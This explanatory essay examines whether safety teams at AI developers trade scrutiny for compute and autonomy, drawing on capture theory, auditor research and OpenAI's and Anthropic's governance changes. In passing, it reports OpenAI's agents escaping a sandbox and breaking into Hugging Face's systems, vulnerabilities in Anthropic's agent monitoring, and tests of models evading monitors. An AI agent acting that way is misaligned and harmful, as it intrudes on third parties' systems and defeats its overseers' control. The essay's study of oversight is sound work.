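# Whether AI safety teams trade scrutiny for compute and autonomy at their developers

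## What AI safety teams do and what a trade would be

AI safety teams are groups of employees at AI companies who research, test or review the risks of their employer's models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind all have such teams. Their work ranges from developing training methods that make a model more honest to judging whether a finished model is too good at breaking into computer networks to release.

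The company that releases the models also hires the safety staff, pays them, sets their budget and chooses their managers. This raises the suspicion that safety staff may go easier on the company than they otherwise would, and get compute or autonomy in return. Compute is the computing power (mostly specialised chips) needed to train, run and test AI models. Autonomy is a team's freedom to choose its work, publish it and manage its resources. In exchange, the staff would give up scrutiny, which means checking the company's models and decisions and reporting findings that management would rather not receive. Scholars of regulation use the term "capture" for the end state of this process, in which the overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

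The suspicion is easy to state and hard to pin down, partly because "safety team" covers people with quite different jobs.

### Three kinds of safety work

Some safety staff research ways to train a model so that it does what people intend, and ways to notice when it doesn't. The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, the team had four years to work out how to keep systems that may be more intelligent than humans acting in accordance with human values. This kind of research uses a lot of compute, because testing a training method means training models with it, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power when it announced it. Safety methods also use compute once they are deployed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety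 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Researchers also need the company's best models to experiment on, long stretches without a deadline, and permission to publish, because their standing in the field depends on papers.

Other staff test models for danger, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon or evade the software that monitors it. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework (a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides) gave this job to a Preparedness team, which was to run evaluations and report regularly to a senior advisory group. Testers need early access to the model and enough time between the end of training and the launch for bad results to affect the launch. Compute helps, but perhaps less than one would think. *Embedded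 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a single employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems. Limited access and manpower held them back more than compute did. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

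Reviewers read the testers' findings and judge whether a release, or a further round of training, should go ahead. They need very little compute, but they do need complete documents, time to read them, and someone obliged to listen. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, weighs the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

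Anthropic's procedure is similar. Staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on the report and on any plans that depend on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to share the decision promptly with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk competitors already create.

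So the people who decide on launches also ultimately control safety staff's compute, time and access. Anthropic's policy gives both roles to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and deployment decisions and oversees whether the policy gets sufficient resources. This could protect safety work, since the person responsible for worrying about risk also influences its funding, but reviewers who annoy the officer may put their own resources at risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

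### Who wants the chips and who does the checking

These differing needs count against the simple account in which a company gives its critics compute in exchange for less scrutiny. The staff who most want compute are researchers, who mostly don't do the checking, and the reviewers who could delay a launch have little use for large amounts of it. OpenAI's 20% compute promise, for example, accompanied a team of alignment researchers, while the Preparedness team did the testing and the Safety Advisory Group did the reviewing. Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute, that would not have kept anyone quiet about a launch unless something tied the researchers' allocation to the reviewers' judgement.

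Anyone who claims that a safety team has traded scrutiny for compute should be able to identify such a tie, which could take several forms. One manager may answer for both groups and negotiate for them together. A reviewer may know that disputing a launch will lead to cuts in colleagues' budget. Or the same person may do research for most of the year and sit on a review panel for a week. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns of a similar problem, in which staff who move from a safety team into internal audit end up auditing controls they recently helped design.

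A trade also requires the company to want something from its safety staff, and they can offer more than their approval of a launch. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies are scared their employees will conclude they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. If he is right, the employer has a strong reason to keep a respected safety researcher, so each side has leverage over the other. A team could use its leverage to get chips and stay quiet, or to get its objections a proper hearing.

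### Five things that people call a trade

A team of ten that tests models for dangerous hacking skills might write a blunt report on a new model in March and a mild one on its successor in September. At least five different histories would produce the same pair of reports, though an outsider who sees only the reports might conclude that someone improperly influenced the team.

The crudest form of trade is an explicit agreement, spoken or written, to scrutinise less in return for resources or autonomy. For example, the head of the testing team might tell the head of research that she will drop her objections to the September launch if her group gets 2,000 chips for the winter, and he agrees. Good evidence of such a deal would be the message, the minutes, or an account from someone who was in the room. A bigger budget after a soft report isn't enough, since budgets at fast-growing companies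 go up anyway.

Implicit dependence can soften a team's reports without anyone discussing a trade. Suppose the head of research sets the testers' chip budget every quarter and has a say in their promotions, but never asks for a milder report. One tester deletes a paragraph that he expects to cause trouble, and his colleagues don't put it back. No document records this influence, so the evidence has to come from comparing early drafts with final ones, or reports from before and after the board takes over the team's budget. It would be strong evidence if the same testers wrote more sharply about models from developers with no control over their budget or promotions. A tester might also admit to softening a report, though people are bad at recognizing this kind of influence on themselves.

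Under selection, a team's views change because its members are replaced, even if nobody changes their mind. The two most worried testers resign in May, and management replaces them with people who think such tests exaggerate the danger. The September report is then a sincere account of what its writers believe. A list of resignations isn't enough to prove selection. OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Those departures fit selection, but they also fit ordinary turnover, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* cautions that people leave companies for all kinds of reasons. The departures of Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell in 2024 are somewhat better evidence, because both said they could be more effective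 outside OpenAI, as PC Gamer reported. But proving selection would still require knowing who took over their work and what those people thought.

Now suppose the testers find something alarming in the successor model, ask for chips to run follow-up tests, and are refused. Management launches anyway and publishes a short summary, which is mild because the follow-up tests never ran. This is subordination, in which management overrules a safety team or denies it resources. However bad the outcome, it isn't a trade, because the team gets nothing in return. The evidence would be a recorded objection and a refused request, with no compensating gain anywhere in the budget. Braver testers would not have helped, because the team lacked stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run or a release rather than just advise against it.

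With integration, the mild report may even be good news. The company moves the ten testers into the group that builds the model. From April they sit in design meetings, where they talk the engineers out of a risky feature, and by September there is less to complain about. But they lose their separate reporting line, because the team's head now works for the person who has to ship the model. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, defended the company's 2026 reorganisation on roughly these grounds. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes his statement to Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions. In such a move the team gives up autonomy and gains influence, which may or may not reduce scrutiny. To find out, one would look for design decisions that changed because a tester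 spoke up early, and then check whether the same testers still file objections when persuasion fails.

Real cases will mix these. For example, critics may leave a subordinated team, which adds a selection effect, and an integrated team may come to depend on its new manager. But evidence for one is not evidence for another, and only the explicit bargain requires anyone to have agreed to scrutinize the developer less.

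### Why the evidence is hard to read

The companies hold nearly every record needed to distinguish between these histories. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". They want auditors to have access to compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews, which is close to what one would need to tell a bargain from subordination. Outsiders currently lack much simpler facts. OpenAI's updated framework of April 2025 did not name the members of its Safety Advisory Group, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the reviewers also ran teams that were waiting for chips.

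The companies also do not publish how many safety staff they have. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the firm Glass.ai to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic added that safety was "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, but it is very hard to check by counting staff.

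Outside inspectors see more, within limits that the companies help set. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Their brief covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, but not how OpenAI treats its own safety staff.

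Much of what the public knows comes from people who have quit. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said publicly in the week he resigned that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, as thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Such testimony is valuable, but it comes from people who disagreed enough to leave or whom the company pushed out. Employees who stay and think the arrangement works have little reason to call a journalist, and those who think it doesn't could lose their jobs by doing so. Some current employees do speak out. Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said publicly that he sees a better than one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,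 2026). But his remarks concern AI in general, and outsiders learn little from them about what happens when a tester objects to a particular launch.

Companies write most of the rest of the record, and they have good reason to publish their successes. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress against its safety goals in public. It also chooses what to redact from its risk reports, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, which rest on published promises alone, will be too low for a company that has good practices but documents little, and too high for one that follows through poorly on its promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart without independent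 audits.

Accounts of halted launches need the same caution, because companies choose which ones to publish and don't announce the launches they should have halted but didn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, since a team that wins its arguments early will have few halted launches to report. Sometimes even whether an event happened is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI denied it (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

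### Four views and five questions of fact

Opinion on this divides roughly four ways. Some people hold that dependence weakens scrutiny, and that a team will soften its findings for whoever controls its compute and its members' careers, even if nobody asks it to. Others think safety staff achieve more within model development, where they can still change a model, than in a separate team that gets involved late. Others believe that companies can build independent oversight of their own, with reporting lines, budgets and pay that the people under review cannot control. And some think that only outsiders can provide the check, however the company is organised. Much of the disagreement depends on five questions of fact: whether safety teams get the compute that companies promise them; whether separate safety teams last; whether safety staff can dissent, publish and leave without being penalised;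 whether safety teams have ever stopped a decision when stopping it would hurt the company; and what became of inside overseers in other industries, which have employed them for much longer. A solid record of insiders stopping launches despite the harm to the company would most weaken the case for relying on outsiders alone, while a run of separate teams that vanish after a year or two would most weaken the case for companies building the independence themselves.

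## The view that dependence weakens scrutiny

People who hold this view mostly accept that safety staff are honest. What worries them is the position those staff are in. Brundage and colleagues, a group of governance researchers whose lead author used to work at OpenAI, write that outsiders "are right to be skeptical of companies 'checking their own homework'", given how the practice has gone in other industries. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies design their internal tests "to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery", and they blame incentives rather than incompetence. These are arguments from incentives and from precedent, and neither paper measures how much softer an AI company's own testers are. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

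1. Management controls what a safety team needs, such as compute, access to models, new hires and promotions.
2. Scrutiny costs management time and money.
3. People protect what they depend on, often without noticing that they are doing so.
4. So a safety team that depends on management will scrutinise it less than an independent team would, even if everybody means well.

The argument borrows from a much older literature about government agencies and accountants, and not all of it fits AI companies.

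### Where the idea of capture comes from

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he described how the agency brought in local interests that were strong enough to wreck it. It handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers, and gained their support. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or survival. The outsiders may get real power, or only a formal role and a share of the blame.

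A company that hires its critics could be doing either. But in Selznick's own case, the absorbed group changed the organisation, which is the opposite of what critics of AI companies fear. The agency absorbed the farm interests, took on their aims, and ended up siding with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. *TVA and the Grass Roots* led scholars to study organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), and the outcome of such a struggle depends on who has power. If safety staff really can hold up a launch, co-optation may change the company more than it changes them.

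In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples is the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most.

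Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now treat the two as inseparable. An anniversary essay in ProMarket admires the article overall but says he "overclaims" when he presents capture as the rule.

Stigler's theory fits a safety team only loosely. An AI company doesn't have to acquire its safety team, because it created the team, and the team has no power to coerce the company's rivals. But his explanation of how small groups get their way still applies. A few people who each gain a lot from a decision can prevail over a much larger group whose members each lose too little to organise. Product staff, for example, take part in a company's launch decisions without the public present.

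### Who controls what the team needs

The claim about control is the easiest of the four to accept. It also applies to outside accountants, who are supposed to be independent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* observes that the companies they audit hire them, pay them and sometimes fire them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. It adds that a large accounting firm may be able to absorb the loss of a client when the partner in charge of that account can't, because the partner's career depends on that client. An in-house safety team is in a position like the partner's, except that it has only ever worked for one company.

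However, management can have control over a team without using it to punish the team. Even for accountants, whom researchers have studied for decades, Moore and colleagues say there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire makes audits worse. In an AI company, this control matters more for researchers than for reviewers, because management can cut researchers' compute without giving a reason, while reviewers will notice if they stop receiving documents.

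### What scrutiny costs management

Scrutiny can delay a launch and lead to safeguards that are expensive to run, such as OpenAI's new monitoring. But a tester who finds a serious flaw a month before release may spare the company a lawsuit or a humiliating recall, so management has selfish reasons to want good testers.

Defenders of the accounting industry made much the same argument, that firms would report bad bookkeeping because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Moore and colleagues reply that those threats are distant and uncertain, while the rewards for keeping a client happy are immediate. They also distinguish the firm's interests from those of the people in it. Likewise, at an AI company, a product manager who has promised a September launch personally suffers the consequences of a delay, whereas the consequences of a disaster two years later fall on the company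 as a whole, or on strangers.

The claim that dependence weakens scrutiny holds only for some findings. If a flaw would embarrass the company within a week, managers and testers both want to catch it. Their interests differ when a finding delays the launch and mostly benefits people outside the company. A captured team could still be excellent at catching embarrassing bugs, so a good record on those is weak evidence that the team is independent.

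### Whether people protect what they depend on

Moore and colleagues think that most auditors never face a choice between an honest audit and collusion with the client, because the pressure on them builds gradually and they don't notice it. Economists had tended to model auditors as making that choice. Moore and colleagues call the gradual process "moral seduction" and base their account on several findings in psychology. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and they examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to approve a slanted proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, which matters because an auditor's job is to approve or reject what the client has written. A committee that reads other people's risk reports and recommends a yes or a no is in a similar position.

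Small concessions can also grow. In their example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, and by the fourth the two are covering it up together. The example is their hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought Andersen down too. The same could happen with AI models, since a reviewer who approved one marginal model has a reason to find a slightly more dangerous successor acceptable.

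Experimental evidence supports the basic effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. An effect found in an experiment may not hold over a career, and professional training might protect people, though the research on auditors that the 2006 article reviews found them prone to the same kinds of bias as everyone else.

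People can also become less critical without any money at stake. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak asked why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009. He thought self-interest was only part of the answer. He proposed that regulators also adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, look up to, or know socially, and he called the result "cultural capture".

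Kwak's anecdotes are more persuasive than the definition. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you." He worked for the bank's regulator, which kept staff on site. Kwak also quotes a blogger who left a US Treasury briefing more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit on offer was cookies. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Kwak cites, a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could see her, but only if they often shared shifts.

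Safety staff are much closer to the people they check than bank examiners are to bankers. They work for the same company and often eat lunch together. The engineers whose model they are criticising may be among the most admired people in their field. Kwak expects these influences to matter most where the question is complicated and the evidence allows several answers, as is the case in many arguments about whether a model is dangerous.

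But Kwak also gives a counterexample, the US Environmental Protection Agency, which people often cite as a regulator that industry hasn't captured. He suggests that this is because people join it to protect the environment, so being tough on polluters is part of who they are, though he notes that other scholars think its staff care more about careers and professional standards. Many AI safety researchers took their jobs because AI frightens them, which ought to protect them from capture in the same way.

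The comparison with environmental regulators is imperfect because a regulator's mission never includes the success of a particular chemical company. A safety researcher may believe that the world is safer if the most careful developer stays ahead, which would give them a principled reason to keep delays short.

### Whether scrutiny then falls

Even if dependence does create pressure to weaken scrutiny, a competing incentive may outweigh it, as Moore and colleagues say. They think the best remedy may be to give professionals an interest in criticising their own work, for instance by making them answer to experts whose respect they need and whose opinions they can't predict.

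Their own story also includes a case that doesn't fit their view well. Arthur Andersen's internal watchdog, the Professional Standards Group, is the closest thing in the story to a safety team. Its scrutiny wasn't softened, even though it depended on Andersen for everything. The problem was that it was subordinate to the firm's top management, which overruled recommendations it made about the Enron account.

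It is hard to prove that dependence weakened scrutiny in a particular case. When US regulators held hearings on auditors in 2000, they looked for a memo or an email that would show deliberate corruption, and industry lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues answer that unconscious bias leaves no such memo, and they compare the task to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak also completely concedes "the identification problem", since every regulatory decision has several possible causes.

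This is a fair answer to people who demand direct proof, but it also limits what the theory's supporters can claim. If capture leaves no trace, a clean record isn't evidence of it. Researchers established the link between smoking and cancer by comparing very large numbers of people, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies to compare.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

Some earlier evidence comes from the ethics staff whom many technology firms employed before AI companies had large safety teams. These staff dealt with matters like privacy and discrimination in ordinary products. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed ethics staff in Silicon Valley and found that they had to work within the industry's existing beliefs that talented engineers can sort out ethical questions themselves, that problems have technical fixes, and that ethics has to be compatible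 with commercial success.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) studied workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics managers used. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

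That last finding suggests that objecting can harm the person who does it, but the studies don't show a team losing its budget because it objected. Much of what the workers describe is also plain subordination. The findings may not carry over to AI safety teams, because ethics staff needed little compute and had less bargaining power than a well-known AI safety researcher has now.

### How a team might ration its objections

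Dependence could reduce scrutiny even when nobody is biased. Suppose a team that reviews launches also has 1,000 chips for its own research, and each objection it raises cuts next year's remaining allocation by 10%. Three objections would leave it with 729 chips, and ten would leave it with 349.

The team's lead cares only about safety. She has ten concerns this year, and she measures each by how many chips' worth of research would do as much good as fixing it. The most serious is worth 300 chips, and the others are worth 150, 90, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 15 and 10. Assume management fixes whatever she objects to. If objecting had no downside, she would raise all ten.

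With the penalty, her first objection loses her 100 chips, the next 90 and the one after that 81, because each cut applies to a smaller total. All three are worth the loss. A fourth would lose her 73 chips to fix a problem worth 60, so she stops. Raising all seven remaining concerns would lose her 380 chips, and together they are worth only 225. By her own standards she is right to keep quiet, but management hears three objections and may conclude that everything else is fine.

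She objects even less if management tends to ignore her. If it acts on only half of her objections, each is worth half as much on average, and she raises just one. A company that stops listening to its safety team will therefore hear fewer complaints, which could easily look like progress.

This can work without anyone announcing the penalty. A one-in-five chance of losing half the chips is the same 10% loss on average. The lead might be wrong about the risk, but she won't find out unless she tests it. The problem disappears if someone not involved in the launch decision sets her budget, or if the reviewers have no research of their own to protect.

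### The main replies

The example assumes that each objection reduces the team's compute. If the reduction were only 1% per objection, the lead would raise all ten concerns and still have 904 chips. Nobody has published an estimate of the real penalty, which could even be negative, since a team that finds a serious problem might get more staff to work on it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said when he resigned in 2024 that the team had been struggling for compute, but a team can be short of compute without having been penalized for objecting. The lack of evidence for a penalty is the most serious gap in the argument, because without a penalty of some size the lead has no reason to ration objections.

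Another reply is that many safety staff could easily find other jobs, so they have little to fear. Fox School's *A balancing act* offers some support from accounting. It describes a study in which auditors resigned rather than compromise their independence for an influential client. A good job offer makes it easier to speak up, but it can't replace access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can give. It also doesn't correct the biases that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found, since their participants were biased without being afraid of anyone. And when the boldest critics leave, the remaining team may be less critical.

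Companies that ignore their safety staff also risk their reputation and, as Wiblin argues, their ability to keep and hire talent. That probably explains part of why they fund such teams. But this leverage works best when staff have raised an objection, because they can then resign in protest if management rejects it. Nobody resigns over the seven concerns that the lead in the example decided not to raise.

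## The view that safety staff do more inside development

The lead in that example rationed her objections because objecting was her only way of affecting a launch. Supporters of integration would have her work alongside the people who train the model, where she could fix some of her ten problems before she had to object to them. They agree that companies can easily ignore a safety team, but they blame the team's distance from the work more than its dependence on management.

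Proponents of this view argue that a separate team sees a model late, after the developers have made most of the choices that shape its behavior. The team has little compute of its own to test its suspicions, and it has to deliver bad news to developers who barely know its members. Someone who works with the developers can suggest a change to the training data in the second week, when it takes only an afternoon to make. The Next Web describes how a central risk team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on", while the people closest to the models write none of the assessments.

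### The reasons OpenAI's leaders gave

Mark Chen defended OpenAI's reorganisation on these grounds in July 2026, when he put the company's safety teams under a joint head of research and safety, Mia Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes his memo to staff, which Wired saw. His reason was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

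The speed of a release affects how much a separate safety team can do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and launched the following March. A separate team can do a lot in that time. But suppose the gap is three weeks, and a dangerous behavior takes two weeks to confirm and four more weeks of training to remove. A team that starts when training ends can then only ask for a delay or accept a weaker fix. If safety staff working inside development notice the behavior halfway through training, the launch may not have to be delayed.

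The weakness in Chen's reasoning is that it treats the pace as fixed. OpenAI chooses its own release dates, though competitors are close behind, and it could allow more time for testing if it has too little. Integration lets it keep the pace, which is probably part of the appeal for executives. That doesn't make integration a bad idea, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond executives' statements.

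Brockman defended OpenAI's next step, spreading the Preparedness team's work across other groups. He said the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and the new structure would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Financial Times reported his remarks, and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeats them.

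Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability as requirements, each with its own standards, and wants to advance them together. He said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If so, the head of development can't go faster without safety staff, which gives her a selfish reason to provide what they need and to want them to finish. Brockman added that a lot of the compute behind Astra, the company's newest model at the time, went into safety and alignment, though he gave no figure.

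His best illustration of why early involvement helps comes from chip design. OpenAI used one of its own models to optimise a chip called Jalapeño. A month before a deadline, the engineers had to choose between studying the model's changes and letting it make more. They let it continue and read the changes afterwards, which was possible only because the design had been written from the start so that they could verify the result. In the same way, a safety researcher who is present early can argue for a model whose reasoning people can monitor. A reviewer who arrives a week before launch can point out that the model is hard to monitor, but by then it is too late to do much about it.

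### Why supporters deny that this is a trade

Supporters accept that an integrated team loses autonomy, but not that it gives up scrutiny. They think people who know how a model was developed can examine it better.

Suppose a model refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. A tester who has only the finished model may find this reassuring, but one who sat with the training team may know that the developers trained the model on very similar requests. In that case, the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests, and her report will be harsher and more accurate than the independent tester's.

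Outsiders can ask for this kind of information, but they have to know that it exists, and even METR and Redwood Research had limited access on site at OpenAI. The gap may widen if companies stop releasing their best systems, because employees may then be the only people who can check them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company and the government. A participant from a non-profit called internal-only use a big risk factor because there would be less information about it.

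Trust also affects what safety researchers hear from engineers. An engineer who expects a safety researcher to use a half-finished result against him will probably wait until he has a better one to share. After the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in 2024, the company moved the remaining researchers into its wider research group. Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety, but several safety experts told The Information, for *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), that separating the team may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

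### How openly insiders talk about risk

The same interviews partly support the claim that companies welcome discussion of risk. Field and colleagues spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, seven of whom then worked at leading AI companies. The company researchers reported regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, and said their employers encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that leaders raised these worries unprompted. Another said that such discussions were "encouraged by the top", whereas academics feared losing funding if they talked about the subject.

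Seven people can't establish what the industry is like, especially as the researchers invited 182 people and found some of the 25 participants through personal contacts. The subject of the interviews is a bigger limitation. These companies hope to build AI that automates AI research, so an employee who worries about it aloud also flatters the company. Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. An employer could enjoy conversations about the next decade and still resent a tester who objects to an upcoming launch.

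In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The firings show that encouragement to discuss the risks of AI is poor evidence of how a company treats people who criticise the company itself, though the order of events doesn't prove that the accusation was the reason.

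### The case for staying

Some safety researchers stay at companies whose plans worry them, as Evan Hubinger does at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that even ten people who take the danger seriously could do useful work inside a company that mostly doesn't.

Ten safety staff at a reluctant company may be able to add a monitor that uses 1% of its compute, or save the records of a model behaving deceptively so that other people can study them. They can't make the company spend half its compute on safety, but management has little reason to refuse requests that hardly slow anything down. If the ten resign, their replacements may be less worried, and perhaps nobody will think to make these requests. On this view, what matters is what would happen if they left, so it makes sense to stay even at a company whose overall conduct they deplore.

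However, this reasoning can justify almost any job. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Stratechery that he was thinking a lot about AI safety before he co-founded the company, and decided that helping AI go "slightly better than it would without me" was the best use of his career. A safety researcher and the company's president can therefore have the same reason for working there. Whether it is a good reason in a particular case depends on what the person has changed, and on whether their presence also helps the company recruit staff or reassure the public.

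Some safety staff concluded that they weren't changing enough from inside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and that only about 16 remained that August. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". His count doesn't show whether those who stayed were achieving more or were just more patient.

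Working inside a developer doesn't guarantee that its leaders will listen. OpenAI employees raised concerns about weak security with top leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people who spoke to The Indian Express for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In August 2026, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

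These employees had access to the people in charge, which integration is supposed to provide. A supporter of integration could answer that they were still complaining about systems that other people ran, and that integration would have let them fix some of the problems themselves. That is plausible for a bad line of code, but less so for a problem that takes a quarter of the engineers to fix, because only senior management can reassign them.

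### Reviewing one's own work

The main objection is that a safety researcher who helps to build a model will later judge her own work. Suppose she persuades the developers to use a particular filter on the training data, and tests months later suggest that it doesn't work. She understands the filter better than anyone else, but a blunt report would embarrass her as well as the developers. The psychology that Moore and colleagues describe in auditors applies more strongly to her, because auditors didn't write the accounts they check.

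People who know a system well can also miss its problems. Brockman told Stratechery that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The interviewer asked why OpenAI, which had been talking about AI's hacking skills since February, hadn't used its models to check whether the sandbox was secure. Part of Brockman's answer was that the weaker models of a few months earlier would have made much less progress. The exchange doesn't establish that the people who built the sandbox also approved it. But the interviewer's question was an obvious one, and outsiders are often better at asking obvious questions, so some sense of us-versus-them is useful in an examiner.

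The researcher's new reporting line adds to the problem. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on OpenAI's July changes, points out that Glaese herself reports to Chen, the head of research. Chen's job is to produce better models, and he wrote in a memo that they are coming out faster. If safety staff and developers disagree about a delay, Chen settles it, and he has a stake in avoiding the delay.

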